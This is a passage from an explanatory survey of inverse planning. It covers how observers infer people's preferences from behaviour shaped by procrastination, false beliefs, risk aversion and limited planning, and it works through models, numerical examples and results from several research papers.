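*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, which works through the same problem, uses eight equally likely rewards, only one of which is too small to make the work worthwhile. Using the same prior, both observers start with a 7/8 probability that the task is worthwhile to Alice. Each also treats the kinds of chooser they consider as equally likely. Their beliefs about the task then change as follows.

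| What the observers have seen | Reliable or erratic only | Naive discounter also possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Six days of waiting | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Eight days of waiting | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Work on the ninth day | 0.89 | 0.998 |

The first observer's belief collapses because a reliable person who wanted the task done would have started early. The work on the ninth day then rules out the other reliable hypothesis, since a reliable person who didn't want the task done wouldn't have started at all. The two erratic hypotheses that remain give Alice's nine days almost the same probability, 0.0013 and 0.0014, so the observer has learned almost nothing about how much she values the task and goes back to the prior. Alice was working to a deadline, but this observer concludes that she acts more or less at random, and puts the probability that she would start a similar task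 on its first day at about 0.55. The second observer puts it at about 0.30.

In the online book's full grid of possible agents, an observer who assumes rationality gives Alice, with two days left, a 0.005 chance of doing the task at the last minute. An observer who also considers discounting gives her a chance of about 0.2. This isn't higher because Alice might still be a rational person who doesn't care, or might discount so steeply that she won't do the work even on the last day.

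### Why waiting can be weak evidence

For a Naive discounter, doing the work today is worth −1 + R/(1 + k), and doing it tomorrow seems to be worth −1/(1 + k) + R/(1 + 2k). If we ignore the small cost of delay, tomorrow looks better whenever R is below 1 + 2k. The comparison is the same every day until the deadline, when her only alternative is not to do the task. She then does it if R is above 1 + k. With k = 2, someone who leaves the task until the last day and then does it must value it at between 3 and 5. Doing the work on the last day is therefore better evidence that she cares about the task than the earlier waiting was that she didn't.

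With the simpler discount curve that economists use, which multiplies the value of everything in the future by b, the waiting can be entirely uninformative about R. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) derives the condition for a naive person to put off a costly task until its deadline:

(1 − b) × cost of the work > b × cost of one period's delay

The left side is what she seems to gain by putting off the work, and the right side is what she seems to lose by the delay. If the work lowers her utility by 1 and a day's delay lowers it by 0.1, she waits whenever b is below about 0.91, which is a mild bias. The value of finishing does not appear in the condition because the benefit lies in the future whether she works today or tomorrow. Eight days of waiting are evidence about b, but an observer who leaves b out of the model has to treat them as evidence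 about R or about noise.

The two observers would have disagreed much less if Alice had never done the work. In an earlier version of the problem, from slides by Evans and colleagues, someone promises to comment on a friend's paper and then puts it off until it is too late. Each day after the promise slightly lowers the person's utility, so promising and then doing nothing is worse than never promising. Both observers infer that the person places little value on helping the friend, though the observer whose models include discounting infers a somewhat higher value. They differ more about what kind of person would do this. Under the assumption of rationality, only someone very erratic would promise and not follow through, whereas a Naive discounter sincerely expects to do the work and then keeps delaying it.

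### Other reasons for working late

People may finish at the last minute for reasons other than giving in to temptation. *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task* (Chebolu and Dayan, 2024) looks at 173 psychology students who had a 16-week semester to spend seven hours as participants in experiments. Some finished early, some worked steadily and some left nearly everything to the end. Chebolu and Dayan simulated students who made decisions in different ways, and several of these ways led students to finish late.

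Impatience and patience can both lead a student to finish late. One simulated student discounts everything at a constant rate and receives no reward until the semester ends. Starting early would bring the effort forward but not the reward, so the best plan is to wait, and the student sticks to it. Another discounts future effort more steeply than future rewards. In week 0 this student plans to begin in week 2, in week 2 plans to begin in week 4, and so on until time is nearly up. A third doesn't discount at all and is waiting for an interesting experiment. When Chebolu and Dayan added discounting to this third case, the delays disappeared because the student took whatever was available now.

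Alice's reward follows soon after the work, so her case excludes the first of these explanations by assumption. An observer who applied the same family of models to the students would risk calling some sensible planners biased. A reminder to start early might help the student who keeps abandoning plans but annoy the other two. The comparison with real students was made only by eye, without fitting the models to the data, so it shows that each explanation is plausible but not how common each one is. Chebolu and Dayan suggest experiments that could distinguish the explanations, such as giving the reward immediately or making every task equally boring.

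### A café that has already closed

A person's false beliefs can mislead an observer after a single action. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks from home to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed will rule out a drink as the purpose of the trip and may conclude that the person wanted a walk. An assistant that drew this conclusion might suggest a scenic route when the person would have preferred to know the café's opening hours.

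Allowing for false beliefs makes the obvious explanation possible again, but doesn't prove it. Steinhardt and Evans also mention someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The person may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

In the closed café example, the person's later behavior usually soon distinguishes the explanations. Someone who wanted a drink discovers the mistake at the locked door and will probably look for another café and come earlier next time, while someone who wanted a walk may well take the same route tomorrow. Ruth's belief that the soup contains peanuts can persist, because it keeps her from ordering the soup and finding out. Forgetting can also recur. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, a person keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them, and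 an observer who assumes perfect memory might conclude that the person intends to reset passwords.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More than Irrational*, inferred a memory limit of this sort from behaviour. Their simulated users navigate a place while their memory of it decays, and the method recovered the rate of decay using fewer than 100 steps. They had set the memory limits themselves, so unlike Evans and colleagues, they could check the inferred limits against the true ones. Real people's forgetting may not follow the model as closely.

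### When the same mistake recurs

The two methods usually agree about preferences when mistakes are rare and unrelated to one another. If Omar prefers the café but chooses wrongly at random about one meal in ten, after 20 meals he will have eaten there about 18 times, and both observers will correctly conclude that he prefers it. More meals make both observers more certain.

Suppose instead that Omar is prone to temptation. He chooses 15 of his 20 meals while standing beside the doughnut shop, and 12 of those are doughnuts. He chooses the other five in advance and picks the café every time. Using the probabilities from the earlier example, an observer who considers only noisy choosers counts 12 doughnut meals against 8 café meals and puts the odds that Omar prefers doughnuts at 6,561 to one. An observer who also considers tempted choosers puts the odds that he prefers the café at about 57,000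 to one. More meals in the same proportions would make both observers more certain, so collecting more data would not resolve their disagreement. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) warn in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that observers of AI systems can likewise mistake systematic errors for preferences.

The second observer's confidence comes almost entirely from the five meals that Omar chose in advance, when temptation didn't affect him. Given only the 15 meals beside the shop, this observer would put the probability that Omar prefers the café at 0.49, while the first would be even more confident that he prefers doughnuts, at odds of 387 million to one. Alice's last day of work has the same role as Omar's advance choices, because it is the only day on which she can't plan to do the task tomorrow. The friend who never received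 any comments had no such day.

A recurring mistake doesn't always lead the simpler method to the wrong preference. Omar eats doughnuts at 80 per cent of his meals beside the shop and 10 per cent of the meals he chooses in advance. Doughnuts therefore make up more than half of his meals only if he is beside the shop for more than four meals in seven. Below that share, with enough meals, both observers conclude that he prefers the café, although the first observer will keep underestimating how often he buys doughnuts beside the shop.

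## How are systematic biases written as decision models?

The observer modelled Omar's temptation with a discount curve and Ruth's worry about peanuts as a false belief. People have many other biases. We can write these down in a more orderly way by starting with the equation for perfect planning and changing one part at a time, instead of inventing a new model for each bias.

### The Bellman equation and its parts

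The equation takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman. Let V(s) be the total utility that a perfect planner can expect from state s onwards. Then

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [U(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

The sum over possible next states is the Q of earlier sections, except that U now depends on the whole step instead of only the current state. A perfect planner takes the action with the highest Q, so V(s) is that highest value.

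V appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer solves it by repetition. It starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. Rawat and Rust explain that each round multiplies the error by at most γ, so all starting guesses lead to the same answer, though slowly if γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, halving the error can take 69 rounds.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan alter each part of the equation to produce a different bias.

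| Part changed | Bias | What replaces it | Rational when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Noise | An average of the actions' values, weighted by exp(β × value) | β → ∞ |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Tⁿ, rescaled to sum to 1 | n = 1 |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | T × exp(ω × [U + γV(s′)]), rescaled to sum to 1 | ω = 0 |
| Utilities | Loss aversion | log(1 + U) for gains, −c × log(1 − U) for losses | Never exactly |
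| Sum of utilities | Attention to extremes | The larger of U and (1 − α)U + αV(s′) | Never exactly |
| Discounting | Myopia | A smaller γ | γ has its original value |
| Discounting | Short horizon | Only h rounds of the calculation, starting from V = 0 | h → ∞ |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | [U + V(s′)] / [1 + kV(s′)] | k → 0, which removes discounting |

To use one of these models, the observer solves the altered equation, instead of the original, for every candidate utility function.

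The noisy planner allows for its own future mistakes. If two actions are worth 3 and 2 and β is 2, a perfect planner values the state at 3 and the noisy planner values it at 2.88. The economists' equation, which Rawat and Rust write out, gives 3.06. This is more than the better action is worth because the person expects to enjoy whichever option has extra appeal at the time. β can also vary between judgements. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with people who rate language models' answers, makes β depend on the responses being judged.

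Two of the biases distort probabilities. Suppose a ferry leaves on time with probability 0.7. Someone with an illusion of control and n = 3 would act as if the probability were 0.93. The same person would treat a probability of 0.3 as 0.07, because the formula exaggerates whichever outcome is more likely, good or bad. An optimist with ω = 1, for whom a punctual ferry is worth 2 more than a late one, would raise 0.7 to 0.95 and 0.3 to 0.76. The two people would therefore behave alike if the ferry were usually on time, but not if it were usually late. The optimist's error also depends on what the optimist wants. If punctuality were worth 4 more, the optimist would raise 0.3 to 0.96.

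Loss aversion changes the utilities, so a person with this bias behaves exactly like a rational person with the altered utilities. A rational person accepts a bet with an even chance of winning 10 or losing 5, because the average gain is 2.5. With a loss-aversion coefficient of c = 2, the bet is worth −0.59 and the person refuses. With c = 1, the person accepts but is still not quite rational, because the logarithm makes a gain of 100 count for less than twice as much as a gain of 10.

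A person who attends to extremes judges an experience by its best moment. Suppose one holiday has three days worth 5 each, and another has days worth 1, 1 and 8. At α = 1, this person chooses the second holiday because of the 8, although its total is only 10 and the first holiday's is 15. At α = 0, only the next step matters.

Lowering γ makes an outcome's weight fall faster with each step of delay. A utility ten steps away keeps 90 per cent of its weight at γ = 0.99 and 0.1 per cent at γ = 0.5. With a short horizon, the agent instead ignores everything after step h, which is also a simple way to represent a person who cannot plan far ahead. The hyperbolic formula in the table cannot produce Omar's change of mind at the shop door. For a single payoff, each step of delay adds k to 1/V, whatever the size of the payoff, so the preference between $70 and $80 a day later never reverses as the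 dates approach. Modelling that reversal requires the pair of equations that Evans and colleagues used.

### False beliefs about how the world responds

A single number such as n or ω can describe only one pattern of error. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) allows a person's beliefs about all the transition probabilities to be wrong. A learner driver who skids on ice may have steered sensibly for a dry road. The observer tries to infer the person's beliefs by finding transition probabilities under which their actions make sense.

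Their method does this in two stages. In the first, people carry out tasks whose goals the observer already knows. Each task i has its own utility function and its own Q, but the believed probabilities T̂ are the same in every task:

Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ T̂(s, a, s′) × [Uᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ × Vᵢ(s′)]

A computer searches for the T̂ that makes the person's actions most probable, while penalising any Q that breaks this equation. In the second stage, the observer uses that T̂ to infer preferences in new tasks by ordinary inverse planning.

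The observer needs more than one known task. If the observer has only seen someone try to reach the café, they can explain every button press by assuming the person believed it led straight there. That explanation fails once the person presses the same buttons on the way to somewhere else. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting T̂ to moves that some button really can make. This helped when the person had confused the buttons in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the confusion varied from place to place.

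They tested the method on a grid of 49 squares with simulated users whose buttons were scrambled, so that "left" might move them down. Ordinary inverse planning assumed that the users knew what the buttons did, and it failed to recover their preferences. It recovered the preferences accurately when it used the beliefs inferred in the first stage. A third method, which inferred beliefs and preferences together from the same behaviour, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, which had the advantage of tasks with known goals.

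Economists use known goals in the same way. Rawat and Rust describe a study that assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game and inferred their beliefs about where to serve. More often, economists assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption.

Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and their actions would have made more sense in a slower game. The researchers built an assistant that inferred where a player expected each button press to take the craft and chose the action that would take it there. Players landed successfully far more often with this help. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

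This is good evidence that the assistant was useful, but weaker evidence that it had found the players' beliefs. The assisted craft moved about 30 per cent more slowly, which would help anyone whose reactions were too slow, even someone who understood the physics perfectly. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people who know the real rules may plan with simpler ones because the real ones are too hard to compute. The forgetful users in Zhu and colleagues' work also know how the world responds, but they make mistakes for a different reason.

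### Aversion to risk

Some people know the possible outcomes and still give the bad ones more weight than their probabilities justify. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, represent such a person by a set P of probability distributions. The person judges each action by its expected cost under the worst distribution in the set:

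risk = max over p in P of E_p[cost]

If P contains only the true distribution, the person is neutral towards risk. If it contains every possible distribution, the person considers only the worst case.

Suppose following another car closely carries a loss of 40 if that car brakes and 0 otherwise, while hanging back always carries a loss of 3. The car brakes with probability 0.025, so a risk-neutral driver expects a loss of 1 from following closely and does so. A driver who assumes the worst braking probability in P, here 0.25, expects a loss of 10 and hangs back. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte et al., 2017) describes conditional value at risk, a common version of this model with one parameter, α. It averages the loss over only the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary expected loss. At α = 0.1, braking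 makes up a quarter of the worst tenth of outcomes, so the loss from following closely is again 10.

Changing the utilities instead would not always work. In a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins $10, and they still prefer it when black wins. No utility for $10 explains both choices, because together they imply that the person expects fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black balls in the second urn. A set of distributions explains both if the person judges each urn by its worst case. If they consider anything from 30 to 70 red balls possible, the worst case in the second urn is a 30 per cent chance of winning, whichever colour wins the $10.

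Majumdar and colleagues start with every possible distribution and use each observed action to remove those the person can't be using, instead of calculating a posterior over P. Each action requires one linear programming calculation. The method cannot restore a distribution it has removed, so if someone is cautious at first and later becomes neutral, it still classifies them as cautious.

Majumdar and colleagues tried this on ten people who used a joystick to steer a simulated car behind an erratic leader that chose a new manoeuvre every two seconds. Drivers faced no uncertainty just after a manoeuvre, so their actions then showed how they weighed distance and effort. Their actions just before the next one showed their attitude to risk. After a minute of driving from each person, the model predicted the gap to the leader better than a risk-neutral model did for eight of the ten, by up to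 about 30 per cent. But several of the gains were tiny, and for one driver the error doubled, from 5.6 to 11.6. The two models' average errors over all ten people were almost equal, at 5.85 and 5.96. For the driver the model predicted worst, nearly every distribution was still in P, and the researchers suggest that the method needed more data.

The players never learned the leader's true probabilities, so a player who hung back might have been cautious or might have overestimated how often the leader braked. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that behaviour in a single environment only partly reveals a person's attitude to risk, and describes how other researchers design further environments to narrow it down.

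### A biased person can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the observer knows the bias. They used simulated people because an experimenter can't assign biases to real people and has no independent record of what they want.

They generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions per state. Leaving each of three particular states gave a utility that could take one of four values, so there were 4³ = 64 possible utility functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour, knew the exact decision model, and calculated the exact posterior over all 64 functions. The score was the log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true function. Lower is better, and an observer who gave all 64 functions equal probability would score 4.16.

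With 30 steps, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than from a rational person. The observer learned most from optimism at ω = 3.16, followed by the illusion of control at n = 0.1 and noise at β = 10. An n of 0.1 is the opposite of an illusion of control, since it turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.52. Loss aversion may be the exception because a loss-averse person still plans perfectly, but with compressed utilities, and so has no particular reason to respond to more differences between utility functions than a rational person does.

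The comparison used each bias at the strength that was best for inference. Many other strengths, particularly extreme ones, made inference worse, so the experiment shows that bias can help inference but not that a typical amount does.

A second test, on a small icy grid with holes and two prizes, shows how a bias can help an observer infer preferences. A rational person detours around a hole to reach a prize worth 4, whether the nearer prize is worth 1 or nothing. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the nearer prize if it is worth anything. Their route is worse for them, but the observer can infer from it whether they value the nearer prize.

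### Mutual information and the myopic driver

The same thing happens with a simulated driver who wants to move into the right-hand lane, between two slower cars, while keeping up speed. Chan and colleagues gave the driver one of four weights on speed, from 0.5 to 4, and varied how many steps ahead the driver planned. When planning 7 steps ahead, the driver merges between the two cars at every weight. When planning 3 or 5 steps ahead, the driver leaves the road to overtake if the weight on speed is high enough, and otherwise merges.

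| Planning horizon | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 1.38 |

An observer who considers four weights equally likely has a log loss of ln 4 = 1.39 before seeing any behaviour, so the observer learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver. The other scores match what the observer would get if the behaviour only sorted the weights into two groups. Splitting them into two pairs leaves two equally likely candidates and a log loss of ln 2 = 0.69. Separating one weight from the other three gives an average log loss of three quarters of ln 3, or 0.82.

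Mutual information measures this sorting:

I(U; policy) = H(U) − H(U | policy)

H(U) is the entropy of the utility function, which measures the observer's uncertainty before seeing any behaviour, and H(U | policy) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the person's whole policy. The difference is the most information about the utility function that any method of inference could gain, on average. This difference is zero if every utility function leads to the same policy, and rises to H(U) if each leads to a different policy, because the observer can then identify the utility function from the policy.

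Chan and colleagues prove that the gap between how much a rational and an irrational person's actions reveal about their preferences can be as large as possible. In their construction, one action is best under every utility function, so a rational person always takes it and reveals nothing. An irrational person could use a different pattern of actions for each utility function, which would reveal it. This kind of irrationality is contrived, so they also prove the result for noisy rationality. One option is worth some positive whole number θ and the other is worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first, while a noisy one takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ.

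The proof assumes that the observer knows β and the exact choice probabilities, but estimating those probabilities can take a lot of data. With β = 1, someone with θ = 10 picks the worthless option about once in 22,000 choices, and someone with θ = 11 about once in 60,000. An observer who saw a few hundred choices could not tell the two people apart.

If the best action is the same whatever a person prefers, an assistant can copy a rational person without learning their preferences, but only while the situation stays the same. Chan and colleagues construct such a problem, then change where the actions lead so that the best choice depends on the person's preferences, θ. An assistant that had watched only a rational person in the original problem would not know what to do in the changed one.

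Uncertainty can similarly make behaviour more revealing. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw, 2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, and proves that their preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. People who can't see the right answer reveal their priorities by choosing which kind of mistake to risk, whereas those who can see it choose it whatever their priorities. The result also covers some people who decide imperfectly.

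### Knowing the bias

All these gains depend on the observer knowing the bias. In their simulations, Chan and colleagues gave the observer both the type and the strength of the bias, and they write that benefiting from irrationality requires a precise model of it. When they gave the observer the standard noisy model instead, its inferences could be worse than the prior.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that an observer can assume a model of someone's bias or learn one from data. Learning it has had mixed results. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* trained a neural network to imitate the way people plan. This sometimes led to better inferences than a wrong assumption did, but the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

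It is also risky to assume a bias from the psychological literature, because the bias may be an artefact of the model researchers used to measure it. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) simulated people who learn from experience by Bayes' rule, without any bias, and fitted a common model of learning to their choices. According to the fitted model, they overweighted good news and evidence that supported their own choices, two biases that researchers often report in real people. A Bayesian learner changes its beliefs less as evidence builds up, and fitting a model with constant learning rates can make this look like bias.

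Based on their results, Chan and colleagues also suggest that people could learn to act with a chosen bias when demonstrating a task to a robot, such as planning only a few steps ahead, so that their behaviour reveals more about what they want. Learning how to use this would require studies with real people.

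## How is limited planning written as a decision model?

A person with an illusion of control or a dread of losses may still think a problem through to the end, but people often stop well before that. Someone who locks themselves out of the house probably planned only as far as the bus stop, rather than misjudging the chance of needing a key. To model this kind of mistake, the observer has to describe how much planning a person does and what they do with an unfinished plan.

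### Why stopping early differs from noise

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes someone walking through three mazes. The first has only a blue star, and the walker goes to it. The second also has an orange star, and the walker goes to that one instead, and so seems to prefer it. In the third, the best route to the orange star is no longer than before but is harder to find, and the walker goes to the blue star.

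Noisy rationality can't explain the change, because the options are equally good in the second and third mazes. A walker who can look only a few moves ahead would find the orange star in one maze and miss it in the other. Limited planning therefore predicts that mistakes cluster where the problem is hard, even if little is at stake.

The mistakes are also correlated across steps. Suppose a walker takes eight steps up a dead end, each worse than the alternative by 1 unit of utility. With β = 2, noisy rationality gives each step a probability of 0.12, so all eight together have a probability of about one in 23 million. If the walker instead plans once, choosing the dead end with probability 0.12, and then follows the plan, the same eight steps have a probability of 0.12. An observer who assumes the mistakes are independent will probably conclude that the walker wanted something in the dead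 end.

### A planner with a search budget

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues turned this idea into a program in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). One of their test problems is Doors, Keys & Gems, a maze with three gems in which each key opens one door and can't be used again. The agent wants one of the gems and proceeds as follows.

1. It draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it will examine before it stops thinking.
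2. It searches for a route to its gem until it finds one or the budget runs out.
3. It follows the route it has, which may end short of the gem.
4. When it reaches the end of the route, or finds itself somewhere unexpected, it draws a new budget and plans again.

The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution. In most of the experiments, the agent has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to give up after each state, and it stops the second time this happens. The average budget is then 38 states. About one budget in ten is below 10, and about one in thirty is above 100.

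The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard route-finding method. For each state s that the agent could examine next, it adds the cost of getting there to an estimate of the remaining distance to the gem. It then picks a state with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/τ)

where f(s) is that total and τ sets how random the search is (the paper writes γ). At τ = 0.1, the agent almost never picks a state that looks one step worse than another. At τ = 0.5, it does so 12 per cent of the time. When the budget runs out, the agent's plan leads to the last state it picked, which usually looks close to the gem.

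The estimate of the remaining distance is called a heuristic, and in this puzzle it ignores doors. It guides the agent even when the agent has not found a complete route. The short-horizon planner that Chan and colleagues used has no heuristic, so if the only prize is beyond its horizon, every action looks equally good. The heuristic can also mislead the agent by making a gem behind two locked doors look close. An agent can therefore plan badly because it searches too little or because its heuristic is poor.

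### Tracking the plans with a particle filter

To calculate the exact posterior, the observer would have to sum over every plan the agent might have made at every step, and there are far too many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a particle filter, which approximates the posterior with a limited number of weighted guesses. Each guess, or particle, consists of a goal and the plan made so far. The observer might start with ten equally weighted particles for each gem.

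Each time the agent moves, the observer advances every particle by one step of its plan. If a plan has run out, the observer runs the agent's planning program to extend it. The observer then multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the agent's observed position, given the particle's predicted position. The method allows for slightly inaccurate observations, so a particle that is one square off isn't eliminated, but its weight falls by a factor of about 3,000 relative to the weight of a particle that is exactly right.

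Suppose the agent walks past the door to the red gem, and this matches the plans of one red particle, eight blue ones and six yellow ones. Adding up the weights for each color gives a probability of about 0.07 for red, 0.53 for blue and 0.40 for yellow, even if none of the particles contains a complete route to a gem.

Over time, a few particles come to hold most of the weight. The observer then draws a new set, copying particles in proportion to their weights. This can eliminate a goal that later turns out to be right, so an optional step proposes changes to the particles. The change may be a goal close to the agent's current position, or a new plan from the point where a particle's route left the agent's actual route. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed this step for failed plans and very inefficient ones, but left it out of their main tests of accuracy and speed.

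### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

In one example, the agent picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem and ignores two more keys that it will need. It then uses its only key on the first door on the way to the blue gem, and this puts the blue gem permanently out of reach. A perfect planner that wanted the blue gem would never do this, but an agent with a small planning budget easily might, because opening the door takes it closer to the gem and its search ended before it found the problem. The particle filter therefore settles on the blue gem as the goal at about the time the agent turns towards the door, and stays there after the plan has failed.

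A noisy-rational observer gives the highest probability to red. Once the key is gone and the agent can't reach any gem, all actions are equally useless under every goal, so this observer learns nothing more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried plan recognition, a method that gives a goal less probability the longer the agent's route is compared with the best route to that goal. It assumes the agent can still reach its goal. After the failure, it went back to treating all three gems as equally likely goals, including the red gem it had already ruled out.

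People's judgements were closer to the particle filter's than to those of noisy rationality. In a small pilot study (the paper reports eight participants, its supplement five), participants watched an agent follow ten routes and judged every six steps which gem it wanted. The correlation with the average human judgement was 0.89 for the particle filter and 0.51 for noisy rationality. Six of the ten routes were chosen because they were inefficient or failed, so the gap would probably be smaller for everyday behaviour.

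The accuracy tests are less one-sided. The table shows how often the true goal was the most probable one after three quarters of a route. Noisy rationality appears twice because solving the whole planning problem often took too much computation. In the last column, the method received the states on the test routes in advance, information a real observer could not have.

| Task | Search budget | Noisy rationality | Noisy rationality with advance information |
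|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems (3 goals) | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Block Words (5 goals) | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Intrusion Detection (20 goals) | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The search-budget model's clearest advantage here is speed. In Doors, Keys & Gems it visited about 2,100 states, while ordinary noisy rationality visited 250,000 and did no better than guessing. When noisy rationality had the information it needed, it identified the right goal slightly more often than the search-budget model. Plan recognition was generally the most accurate method, though it needed up to 30 times as much computation per step. Most of these tasks do not allow irreversible failures, so the scores barely measure how well the search-budget model handles them, which is what it was designed to do.

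According to NeurIPS's meta-review of the paper (2020), the reviewers were mainly concerned that the method assumes that the effects of actions are certain and that the observer knows how the agent plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the second assumption. On routes chosen by five people, accuracy was 0.79 in Doors, Keys & Gems and 0.73 in Block Words. It fell to 0.43 in Block Words when the agent used a much cruder heuristic than the observer assumed. Part of that drop came from the agent's erratic behaviour, since accuracy was only 0.37 even when the observer assumed the right heuristic.

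The 2020 method also needs a short list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) instead lets the observer think of new goals while watching. For example, if someone building a word from lettered blocks puts "i" on top of "n", the observer may propose "pink". In robotics, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) also infers people's intentions by inverting a planner with limits on its choice of tasks and its movements.

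### Mistaken goals and mistaken actions

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two more kinds of mistake to the search-budget model. At each step, the agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" when it means "pear". It may also carry out an action it didn't intend, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. How long an error lasts helps the observer tell the different kinds of mistake apart. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys may have made a slip. If they reach the bus stop before turning back, they probably planned badly.

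In the first experiment, 18 people judged an agent's goal in 16 Doors, Keys & Gems routes. The full model's correlation with their average judgements was 0.87. In one route, the agent wastes a key on the first door to the red gem. People recognised its goal as soon as the door opened, even though they could see that the agent would never reach the gem. At that moment, the noisy-rational model assigned a lower probability to red and a higher one to yellow, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

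In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks into words, and the correlation was 0.86. When the agent spelled "paer", people inferred that it meant "pear". The noisy-rational model gave more probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

The full model wasn't best for every kind of mistake. In the maze, models with only action errors slightly outperformed it on routes where the agent had taken just a few wrong steps. Noisy rationality also did well in the block task when a planning mistake took only one or two moves to undo, presumably because a short detour looks like a slip. A planning model is therefore most useful when people follow a bad plan for some time.

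People could infer the agent's goal without recognising its mistakes. Alanqary and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake. Participants noticed 81 per cent of the mistakes in the maze and 70 per cent in the block task, but they correctly identified the mistaken actions only 20 per cent of the time.

### Inferring how long someone thinks

In the two models above, the observer assumes a distribution of search budgets. Jacob and colleagues infer it from behaviour, together with the utility function. The probability of an action is an average over possible budgets B:

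P(a | s) = Σ P(B) × P(a | s, U, B)

P(B) can differ between people or groups. P(a | s, U, B) is the probability that someone who stops planning after B rounds takes action a. Jacob and colleagues search for the best-fitting utility function and budget distribution instead of calculating a full posterior over both.

This would be slow if the observer had to plan from scratch for every budget. Jacob and colleagues therefore use anytime algorithms, which can stop after any round and give their best answer so far. A 20-round calculation also produces the answers for all the smaller budgets, so the observer runs 20 rounds instead of the 210 it would take to run each budget from 1 to 20 separately.

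They tried the method on three tasks in which the budget measures different things. The scores are percentages of correct predictions.

| Task | What the budget counts | Inferred budget | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mazes | Moves the walker looks ahead | 44 | 20 |
| Describing colours | Rounds of reasoning about the other player | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Chess | Positions the player searches | 44.17 | 43.77 |

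The mazes had five exits, and the simulated walkers looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The method recovered these numbers almost perfectly. The alternative model, noisy rationality, estimated about the same β for all five walkers, so it missed the difference in how far ahead they looked. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining wrong predictions came from errors in the inferred utilities. Even when the observer's model was exactly right, then, it was easier to learn how far the walkers planned than what they wanted.

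In the colour game, one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out of three. A player might call purple "blue" if one of the other colours is also purple. The table gives the result with players grouped by skill. When Jacob and colleagues grouped the rounds by difficulty instead, noisy rationality did slightly better, at 83.5 against 82.7, and a model with no reasoning about the other player scored 83.3. The inferred budgets were still informative, since the weakest players seemed to use words only literally, while stronger players sometimes reasoned about how their partner would understand them.

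In chess, the alternative was a search model that varied how much players relied on their first instinct rather than how long they searched. The difference of 0.4 percentage points is about 50 of the 12,040 test moves. The inferred amount of search increased with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, as expected if it measured real thinking. But the analysis assumed that every player wanted to win, so it tests whether the method can infer a budget and provides little evidence about whether it can infer preferences.

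### Foresight that changes with the situation

How far ahead a person plans can change from one moment to the next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 52 people who guided a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who drove a simulated car along a highway.

The method learns one utility function and several policies that share it. In the road-crossing task, utility is summed explicitly over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps, depending on the policy. In the driving task, the range is 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Each policy uses a learned estimate of the utility beyond those steps, so later outcomes can still affect its choices. A separate network, the router, sets the weight of each policy based on the current state.

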